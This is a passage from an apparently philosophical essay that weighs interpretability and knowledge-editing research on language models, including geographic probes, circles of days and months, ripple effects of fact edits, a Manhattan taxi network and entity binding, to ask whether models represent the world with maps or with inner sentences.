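They also proved that a linear probe can read coordinates from such waves. This may explain why the probe fails on whole continents left out of the fitting, since a sum of waves fitted to four continents may not give correct coordinates on a fifth. If so, the failure doesn't show that the model's layout of the fifth continent is disordered.

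The layout doesn't depend on month names occurring together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between one month and another, the months' word vectors still formed a circle in calendar order (leaving out the ambiguous "May"). Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons, and a handful of them were enough to restore the order.

This explains where the layouts come from, but it doesn't show that they aren't maps. "Ski" occurs near "December" because of the northern winter, and a map compiled entirely from written reports is still a map. The explanation does make finding a layout weaker evidence that the model uses it, because a model trained on text is likely to acquire the circle of months whether or not it ever calculates with it.

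### When a correspondence counts

More exactly, a structural correspondence, such as the one between the Othello network's codes and the board, is a mapping from vehicles to things that preserves a relation. In symbols, if f maps each vehicle to a thing, R is a relation among the vehicles and S is a relation among the things, then for all vehicles a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

For latitude, the vehicles are the activations for city names, and f maps each activation to its city. R(a, b) holds if w · a is greater than w · b, and S is the relation of being further north. If the probe ranks all the cities correctly, the correspondence is perfect.

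Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Any set of objects can be paired with an equally large set of cities, and we can say that one object "outranks" another if its city is further north. The objects then correspond to the cities, but only because we defined "outranks" that way. Even if we require a more natural relation, such as order along a straight line, correspondences are still easy to find for a small set of objects. An activation in the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 numbers. Barring special coincidences, seven points in a space that large can be put in any order by choosing a suitable direction, so one direction gives the days of the week in calendar order and another gives them in alphabetical order. It is much harder to find a direction this way that also works for thousands of names the probe wasn't trained on.

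In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out that if correspondence were enough for representation, almost anything would represent almost anything else. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he also requires the system to exploit the correspondence, and he divides this requirement into two parts.

One requirement is causal sensitivity, which means the system must respond to the differences that make up the correspondence. Shea imagines that a person's neurons differ slightly in hue and that the hues happen to match some relation in her surroundings. Her brain doesn't represent that relation by hue, because nothing in the brain responds to hue. The system's success must also depend on how good the correspondence is. If distances in a frog's neural activity matched distances between asteroids in a remote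 galaxy, the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Both parts may hold for place cells. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find the shortest way to a goal. The route is good only if the connections match the layout of the places.

Language models raise an extra difficulty. Similarities among their activations for colour words match similarities among colours, but perhaps only because both match the way people use the words. The model could then be using a correspondence with language, and the match with colours would be a by-product.

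### Circles of days and months

Days and months are a cleaner test than cities of whether a model exploits its map-like representations, because a model that uses a circle of days or months should be able to count around it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. When they grouped similar entries, the days or months in some groups formed a circle in calendar order.

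Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B completed 29 of 49 prompts about days correctly and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B completed 31 and 125. GPT-2, an older model, completed only 8 and 10, although it also has the circles. In the two better models, they replaced a day's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They concluded that the two models use the circles to compute their answers.

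Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion about a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. They showed this by copying part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into prompts about months, after which the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the month prompt into unrelated sums made it answer "14". In one layer, 28 neurons do much of the adding for plain sums, months, days and hours. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Feucht and colleagues could not find the circle of months for the answer at the point where the model combines the two numbers, and it appeared only several layers later.

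The two sets of results are compatible. Replacing August's point with another month's changes the answer as long as later layers can decode the month from its point. They could do this even if the months were arranged at random, provided each had a distinct position. The intervention shows that the model uses the individual points, while Shea's requirement concerns the relations between them.

If Llama-3.1-8B uses circles in this task, the circles represent numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. In the group with period 10, a sum n corresponds to the angle 2πn/10, so 14 and 24 have the same angle. When Feucht and colleagues set these angles to those of a different sum, the model's answers moved towards the month matching that sum, although the researchers had to make the change ten times stronger than expected from normal activations.

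Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday on the circle than "very early on Monday" does, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between days have meaning. Times of day shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. In prompts where the model had to say when a train leaves, moving the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large change in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

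Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gap between them either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the days and moved inwards as the odds became more even. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that days are themselves discrete, so colours or places might give a different result. A map can still consist of separate states, since an Othello board has no positions between its squares, but it is risky to assume that every point on a smooth curve drawn through a few activations has a meaning.

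### Layouts that form from a prompt

Word associations in the training text can't explain a layout that first appears in a model's prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues placed familiar words at random on a grid or ring, listed the words along a random walk between neighbours, and gave the list to a language model. When the list was long enough, the model's activations for the words came to match the grid or ring, despite the words' usual meanings. Associations within the prompt may still explain this, since neighbouring words follow one another in the list.

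*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for a five-by-five grid. One of its measures compares the distances between activations with the distances on the grid. Another falls as the activations of neighbouring words become more alike. Both improved as the prompt grew longer, yet the models often could not use the new layout flexibly in other tasks. As with the circle of months, the activations corresponded well to the layout, but the models lacked the abilities expected of a thinker who consulted a map.

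*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing relations between things. The researchers found a three-dimensional space in a model's activations that seemed to encode the positions of objects. They pushed activations along its axes to change which spatial relation the model reported, and this worked in 74.3% of 600 cases. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but 62% for "in front" and only 5% for "behind". If the model read positions off a single front-to-back axis, the rates for "in front" and "behind" would probably be similar. The researchers made the change at the last position in the prompt, so they may sometimes have pushed the model towards a particular word instead of changing its representation of an object's position.

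Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, studied a layout with a different subject. They trained a transformer on symbols from a simple random process that is always in one of three hidden states. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, but she can assign each state a probability. If p(i) is her probability for state i, then after seeing symbol x her new probability for state j is proportional to

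Σ<sub>i</sub> p(i) × P(x, j | i),

where the last factor is the chance that the process emits x and moves to j when it is in i. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they fix a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points she can reach form an intricate fractal pattern.

Shai and colleagues found a linear projection of the network's activations that closely resembled this fractal, and the match was closer when prediction error was lower. A few freely chosen weights could hardly produce such a pattern from unrelated activations. Unlike the gaps between the days, the points between the corners have a meaning, because the layout reflects how confident an observer should be in each state. That layout would exist even if the three states had no spatial arrangement. A "belief state" in this technical sense is a set of probabilities, which doesn't amount to a belief that the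 process is in a particular state.

### Whether a model uses its geography

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether language models exploit their representations of places. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. As Williams describes the experiment, they then pushed a city's activation away from the one that matched its true coordinates and asked the model to name the city's country. This markedly reduced accuracy. Pushing the activation towards the true coordinates improved accuracy slightly.

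Williams regards this as suggestive but notes that the researchers didn't compare the effect with the effect of disturbing a correspondence with word statistics. He proposes adjusting each correspondence separately to see which matters more. This is possible only where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the country's capital.

Williams also questions what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict how people complete a sentence about Poland's capital, even though the answer would be false. Williams argues that a system's tasks depend on what its training rewarded. Training on next words rewards likely continuations, so the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' models should depend on how well they predict those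 continuations. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true, which gives models trained this way a task that concerns Poland itself. He allows that a model trained only on next words might still use a correspondence with the world to predict text.

The experiment is also limited because it tests whether a model can name a city's country, which a gazetteer can do. To show that a model uses spatial relations, researchers would need to ask which of two cities is further north or what lies between them, and check that the answers match the altered positions. Williams finds better evidence of sensitivity to relations in work on capitals by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that adding one fixed list of numbers shifted models' output from "Poland" towards "Warsaw" and from "China" towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, though, and the relation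 between a country and its capital isn't spatial.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for representation in language models that resemble Millière and Buckner's three conditions: information, use and the capacity to misrepresent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the link she draws between information and probing. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she includes the capacity to misrepresent because accurate representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. A state meets her criterion for use if interfering with it makes performance worse, as happens in Chen and colleagues' models. But her criteria concern the information that states carry, so a gazetteer could meet them just as a map could.

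*Representation in large language models* rejects the criterion about misrepresentation, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success. This seems right for geography, since a model whose latitudes were all off by 300 kilometres could still name the right country for most cities. Errors would be more informative if the task depended on relations between places. Rome is slightly further north than New York, though many people would guess otherwise. If a probe placed Rome south of New York and the model gave the same answer, a misplaced point on an internal map might explain the mistake. The model could also have learned the mistake from its training text, so the test would work best with pairs of cities that hardly anyone has compared.

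## Whether changing one item changes the rest

The map view and the sentence view differ most clearly over what happens when a thinker changes her mind. Ten landmarks on a map have 45 pairwise distances. If the mapmaker moves one landmark, its distances to the other nine generally all change at once, and she has nothing else to correct. If she had written the 45 distances as sentences, she would have to find and rewrite nine of them, and the list would be inconsistent until she finished.

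The distances on a flat map are always consistent with each other. A map of ten landmarks has 20 coordinates, two for each landmark. Three of these numbers only set the position and orientation of the whole pattern, so the other 17 determine all 45 distances between landmarks. A list of sentences could state any 45 distances, but almost no set chosen at random would fit an arrangement of landmarks on a flat map.

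The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents effortless updating as an argument for maps. When someone learns that a mountain is further north than she thought, many of her other beliefs seem to change too, including her beliefs about how far it is from the coast and which way to walk from it to an oasis. If these beliefs were separate sentences, each change would take an inference, and people don't seem to be making that many inferences.

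A defender of the language of thought can reply that a thinker might store only positions, in ten sentences such as "the mountain is at (3, 7)", and calculate distances when she needs them. If the mountain moved, she would revise only one sentence. So the argument works against a mind that stores every relation separately, but not against every mind that thinks in sentences. Moving an item on a map also changes only what the map shows by position. If a printed note gives the mountain's county, the note stays the same even when the mountain is moved to a different county.

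The main counter-argument is that people often fail to update. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan describes a friend whose television went dark during a power cut, so he went upstairs to turn on the computer and check his email instead. He knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity. The map view has trouble explaining this, because a single map of a house without power would have shown the computer off too. The sentence view easily explains it as a failure to draw an inference, but has more trouble than the map view in explaining how people update without effort.

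### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can run a version of this test on language models by changing one fact in a model's weights and checking what else changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed an influential method for this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's name, which made the model less likely to give the right answer, and then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Outside the last layers, the most effective activations were in the middle layers at the end of the name, where the effect came mostly from the perceptrons.

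Meng and colleagues then treated one weight matrix W in such a perceptron as a memory. The name produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the matrix turns it into another list Wk, the value, which carries what the model associates with the name. To insert a new fact, they took the key k\* for the subject, searched for a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer, and replaced W with

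Ŵ = W + Λ(C<sup>−1</sup>k\*)<sup>T</sup>.

Here C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and Λ is a list of numbers chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the product (C<sup>−1</sup>k\*) · k, which is small for most keys that don't resemble k\*.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests a method for editing single facts in a language model, using 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it rated the correct answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. The edit could also change other claims about the same subject. When the physicist Pierre Curie's field was changed to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated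 with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These claims fit the new field, but the edit doesn't imply them.

A well-known edit of this kind changes a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the edited model writes about the tower as if it were in Rome only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". Given a prompt without them, it describes the Colosseum as if the model had not been edited. This follows from the formula, because without the name no key resembles k\*, so the model never retrieves the new value. *But is it really in Rome?* adds that the edits mostly apply to words rather than concepts, so changing a fact about "cheese" would not change it for "fromage".

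Moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome on a map would also change which sights each city has. Meng and colleagues' edit to the model was more like changing the "Eiffel Tower" entry in an index, which leaves the entries for Paris and Rome as they were. But they designed their method to change a single association, so its narrow effect is weak evidence that the model stores facts as separate entries. In later experiments, how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer had almost no correlation with how well an edit there worked. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

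### How far an edit spreads

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing one of a model's answers changes others that depend on it. For instance, a model that is changed to answer that vipers are vertebrates should also answer that they have brains. In models with about 100 million weights, they found only limited consistency. Many of the dependencies between answers made no sense, and a few answers influenced a large share of the others.

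Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a larger test from thousands of edits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Carminowe should then have Prince as a sibling, and the relationship should also hold under Prince's full name, Prince Rogers Nelson. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the answer to a question about its founder's siblings should change too. But Tyka Nelson should still be his sister, and his mother should be the same.

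Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was between 38% and 66% across the editing methods and models. Edits almost always carried over to other names for the same subject, but much less often to logical consequences. With Meng and colleagues' method, the model GPT-J correctly answered 53.8% of the questions about logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for famous ones, about which it presumably had more facts to revise.

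If a model stored facts as a list of sentences, it should still give the old answers about related facts when an edit fails to spread to them. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of Meng and colleagues' method on LLaMA, and the model gave the old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it either declined to answer or said something wrong or irrelevant. Edits also changed facts that should have stayed the same. After edits, GPT-2 correctly answered only 34% to 39% of questions about unaffected facts concerning the same subject, such as who Prince's mother was. Changing one item therefore often changed others, but not as one would expect from a map or a well-kept list.

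*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects of edits mainly to correlations in the network's activation space. Changing an item on a map also changes its relations to its neighbours. But items that are close together in a network's activation space need not depend on one another in the world, so an edit can spread to the wrong facts.

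Without changing any weights, Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This improved average accuracy over Meng and colleagues' method by more than 10 points for one model and 29 points for another. In Chalmers's terms, the models handled a new fact better in their temporary activity than in their permanent connections. This suggests that much of the failure comes from how researchers insert facts, and that the models have some ability to work out consequences.

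Newer work has not removed the problem. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that 31.9% of the related questions in its test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edit. A model could get these right by copying, so overall scores can overstate how far edits spread. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the test to two language models that fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. They scored 33% and 50% on logical consequences, but on only nine and eight edits respectively. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) notes that some methods use logical rules or an external graph of related facts to help edits spread. Such rules supply the inferences that the sentence view requires, but their usefulness to engineers is not evidence that models already reason with them.

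### The streets of Manhattan

Edits may damage a model, so it also helps to test whether an unedited network's knowledge is consistent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each given as an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

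Almost all of the networks' top predictions were legal turns, and 97% of the routes the first network produced for new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible. Linear probes also identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time. Vafa and colleagues considered these tests too easy. They illustrated this with a version of Connect Four in which players fill seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

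Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks connect different routes properly. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, allow exactly the same continuations. A network with one consistent map should accept the same continuations after both, and the compression score measures how far it does. Routes that end in different places should allow different continuations, and the distinction score measures how many of these differences the network reproduces. A perfect network would score 1 on both. The researchers also forced the taxi to make random detours.

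| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a street map from routes that the third network produced. It included streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors didn't explain the result. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. They found the same contrast between the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The one trained on random games did well on both scores and coped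 with forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both scores and failed at the first forced move.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues later studied how networks adapt to new tasks. They gave a network a few examples of a task whose answer depends only on the current state, such as the position on a board, and checked whether it treated inputs alike when they led to the same state. They found that networks tend to group states that allow the same next moves. A network that does this would confuse two intersections with the same legal turns.

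In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a much better map inside the random-walk network than the reconstruction suggests. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the code for its real intersection and adding the code for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would be right from the new position. When they used the codes of random intersections instead, it did so in 8%.

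The network also represents which streets connect the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for an intersection and gave the network a turn, the code for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets. They trace the network's errors to overlap among the codes. Most of the variation among 4,516 intersection codes fits into 244 dimensions, so one code can partly activate another. The signal for the taxi's true position weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination. Detours often create this situation, which training rarely covered. A wrong code can then take over, so the network loses track of the taxi's position and makes a turn that is legal somewhere else.

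Two further results support this explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride, the share of detoured rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Many failures remained, so the network may have problems besides losing track of position. The same method could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections in the other two networks, so they have no comparable map, and Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for them.

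The random-walk network also gives better evidence than Othello that a network uses relations between places. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a circle in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

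Training rides started only nine moves from their destinations, yet the network reached 81% of destinations that were typically 32 moves away. This is hard to explain if the network memorised a direction for each of the roughly 21 million pairs of intersections. It seems more likely to work out the direction from something like a common layout. A linear probe can read latitude and longitude from the intersection codes almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that the network uses that layout. They also didn't test whether changing the code for one destination's location makes the compass give new directions to it from everywhere else, which would be close to the original test with ten landmarks.

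### Objects in boxes

Manhattan's streets stay the same throughout training, so a network can build its map of them gradually. A reader of a story has to keep up with changes as they happen. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in every box, describes some changes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an incomplete sentence about the contents of one box.

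If a model updated a complete picture of the boxes as it read, probes should be able to find every object's location at the end of the text. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were less than 30% accurate for the objects in the text, where chance was about 12%. But probes that tested only whether an object was in the box named in the final sentence were almost 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. Tang and colleagues also looked for signs that the model worked through the changes one after another in its layers, and found none. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information all at once, and only when the text requires it.

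The model's way of handling removals is far from using a map. It marks the removed object, whichever box the object is in, and the mark makes that object a less likely answer for every box. This usually works because each object in the standard test is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if a text said that a hat was in Box 3 and then said to remove the hat from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark corrected about 60% or more of these errors. When a text removed an object and later put it back, the smaller model left it out 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%, so some of these failures become less common as models grow.

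Other research has found that networks do track a changing state. The Othello network keeps its board up to date, though by local rules, and the taxi network tracks its position from one move to the next. Tang and colleagues also mention work by Belinda Li, Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025), in which small models combined a series of changes step by step through their layers. Tang's group suspects that its own result differs because every instruction in the box texts names the object it affects. A model can therefore wait until the question to retrieve the relevant sentences, whereas an Othello move doesn't name the discs it turns over.

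This explanation makes the evidence against maps less general. The box text is already a list of sentences that the model can access at any time, so a map would add little, and a person with the text in front of her might not build one either. The finding is still evidence against the idea that language models automatically turn text into a single consistent picture.

### An atlas instead of a map

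The map view can accommodate failures to update if a thinker has several maps. Lewis once found that he had inconsistent beliefs about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No single map can show all this. Egan argues that it wouldn't help to credit Lewis with one inconsistent picture, because someone in his position uses one consistent picture on Nassau Street and another beside the railway, and doesn't act as if the town were geometrically impossible. Egan adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's suggestion that belief is like an atlas, from which a thinker selects a map to guide her actions.

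An atlas explains more than contradictory beliefs. Egan's friend may have updated the map he used for the television but not the one he used for the computer. In another of Egan's examples, a woman can't name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music*, but confidently says yes when asked whether it is Gretl. One of her maps contains the name, but she doesn't use that map to answer the first question. Separate maps can also be an advantage, because they let a thinker keep errors from an unreliable source away from their other beliefs.

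But the extra maps reduce the benefit that made maps attractive. Both of Lewis's maps showed the street as parallel to the railway, so he would have had to correct that mistake twice. If a landmark is on five maps, moving it takes five changes, and the thinker needs a way to recognise that the five marks stand for the same landmark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this redundancy, and the need for mechanisms that relate the maps, among the complications of the view. The more maps there are, and the less each one shows, the more updating them resembles correcting a list of sentences. The links between maps may also need a different format, because neither map can use position to show that a station on one is the same station as on the other, which isn't a fact about where anything is.

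A theory of this kind also has to specify which map guides which behaviour. Listing the circumstances in which a thinker uses each map is not enough, because a thinker can use two at once. In Egan's version of Robert Stalnaker's chess example, a shrewd but inarticulate player makes expert moves while giving his friends terrible advice, so different bodies of belief guide his moves and his advice. The theory must also specify which evidence changes which map. If all new evidence changed every map, the maps would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how they came to differ.

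The theory could fit any behaviour if it set no limit on how many maps a thinker can have, a danger Egan credits Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo with pointing out. For example, one could say that an edited language model uses one map when a prompt names the Eiffel Tower and another when a prompt asks about Rome, but this only redescribes the result. One remedy Egan mentions is to require the maps to match the thinker's internal structure. This is easier to check in networks than in people, because researchers can look for separate representations and alter them.

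If researchers identified the maps in advance, the theory would predict that a change spreads freely within a map and stops at its edge. Cohen and colleagues' results are discouraging for this prediction. A person's parents and siblings would naturally belong on one map, like the family trees Camp discusses. Yet in a test that included edits to family relations, such as Prince's, the expected consequences often failed to follow, and facts that should have stayed the same often changed. A defender of the atlas could answer that each family relation has its own map, but then almost no updating would be effortless. A more plausible answer is that the editing methods are at fault, since the same kinds of model did better when researchers stated the new fact in the prompt.

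## Systematic thought and the binding of things to their properties

Effortless updating is an argument for maps, but the best-known argument for inner sentences starts from the fact that people who can think one thing can also think other things built from the same parts. Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this fact to challenge neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

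### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has learned a language by memorising a phrase book. The second person might know how to say that John loves the girl and have no idea how to say that the girl loves John, because each phrase is a separate item to learn. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thinkers aren't either, and they call this property systematicity. Their argument goes as follows:

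1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. This isn't a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Constituent structure explains it. If the thought that John loves Mary is an inner sentence with parts for John, loving and Mary, a thinker who has it already has everything she needs for the thought that Mary loves John.
4. A neural network either has representations with this structure or lacks them. If it lacks them, it can't explain systematicity. If it has them, it is only one way of building a mind that thinks in sentences.

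Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that someone could build a network with one unit for the thought "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". But it would be just as easy to leave out the second unit, so the network's design wouldn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the same standard to inner sentences in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). A grammar could allow "John" only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. A mind with this grammar would think in structured sentences but couldn't think that Mary loves John. Constituent structure therefore explains systematicity only if any name can fill any role. Defenders of the language of thought can accept this, since they already list role-filler independence among its properties. But it means that researchers who find separate parts in a network also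 need to check whether the parts can change places.

### Recombining the parts of a map

Camp replies in *Thinking with Maps* that recombination doesn't require sentences, since maps also have parts that recur and change places. Anyone who can read a map with a black disc on e4 and a white one on d5 can read a map with the colours exchanged. The Othello network has a similar ability. After researchers edited single squares, its predictions fitted boards that no legal game can reach, so it isn't limited to arrangements in its training data. With one code for each state of each square, 192 codes are enough to represent any of 3<sup>64</sup> boards (about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>).

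The usual reply draws on the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F and has an idea of what it is to be G, she can think that a is G. Likewise, if she can think about b, she can think that b is F. Maps meet this requirement only within one domain and for one relation. A woman with a mental map of her village can move the baker's marker anywhere on it, but no arrangement of the markers can represent that the baker is jealous of the miller.

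A thinker with a separate diagram for each relation would still need links between the diagrams, like those an atlas needed between its pages. The thought that the baker's sister lives north of the mill draws on both a family tree and a map, so the thinker must treat a name on the tree and a marker on the map as standing for the same woman.

A format that recombines ideas only within one domain suits baboons, which think flexibly about rank and family but not much else. But adult humans seem to combine ideas across domains, which is hard to explain if all their beliefs are on maps. In neural networks, we can ask whether the representation of a thing combines with many kinds of property or only one.

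### One set, two pairings

A system that recombines parts also has to keep track of which part goes with which. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. If a model's activations recorded only the set Greg, Anna, Italy, France, the model couldn't distinguish this text from one in which Greg lives in France and Anna in Italy. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Chalmers similarly argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

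The problem is acute for networks because they combine information largely by adding. Suppose the codes are (0.6, 0.8) for Greg, (0.8, −0.6) for Anna, (2, 1) for Italy and (1, 3) for France. The four codes add up to (4.4, 4.2) whether Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France or the other way round.

One solution would be a separate code for each combination, such as "Greg in Italy". But *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) considers the number of codes this would take for natural language "hopelessly large". Such a set of codes would also be a phrase book of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn describe.

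Paul Smolensky's tensor products solve the problem by multiplying before adding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, write the code for a whole structure as

Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>,

where each filler f<sub>i</sub> is multiplied by its role r<sub>i</sub> to make a grid of numbers, and the network adds up the grids. We can treat each person as a role and the country as its filler, and give each person's numbers the rows. If Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France, the rows of the total are (2, 3) and (1, −1). If they exchange countries, the rows are (2.2, 2.6) and (−0.4, 1.8), so the grid now distinguishes the two texts.

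The network can also find out where Greg lives by weighting the rows with his two numbers and adding them. For the first grid, this gives

0.6 × (2, 3) + 0.8 × (1, −1) = (2, 1),

which is the code for Italy. The same calculation on the second grid gives (1, 3), the code for France.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this isn't real constituent structure. Whenever someone writes "Greg lives in Italy", the word "Italy" is on the page and can have effects of its own. But the code (2, 1) doesn't appear anywhere in the first grid. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give much the same reason for denying that tensor products have role-filler independence.

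The objection is weaker than it looks, because whether Italy's code is visibly "in" the grid depends partly on the axes researchers use to write it down. If Greg's code were (1, 0) and Anna's (0, 1), the rows of the first grid would be (2, 1) and (1, 3), which are the codes for Italy and France. The two versions differ only by a rotation and a reflection, which a network can undo with weighted sums. As McCoy and colleagues point out, such changes hide the structure from people but not necessarily from a network. A better test is whether later layers respond to Italy in the same way regardless of who lives there, which researchers can find out by experiment.

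### Shared codes for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, investigated how language models solve the binding problem in practice. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts saying, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model gives matching tags to things that belong together. In their notation, the activations for the first pair are

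Alice: f<sub>E</sub>(Alice) + b<sub>E</sub>(0)  
France: f<sub>A</sub>(France) + b<sub>A</sub>(0),

where f depends on the word and b is the tag. Bob and Thailand have the tags b<sub>E</sub>(1) and b<sub>A</sub>(1). To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples and used it to swap the countries' tags. The model's accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both made the tags match again, and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Equally large changes in random directions made almost no difference.

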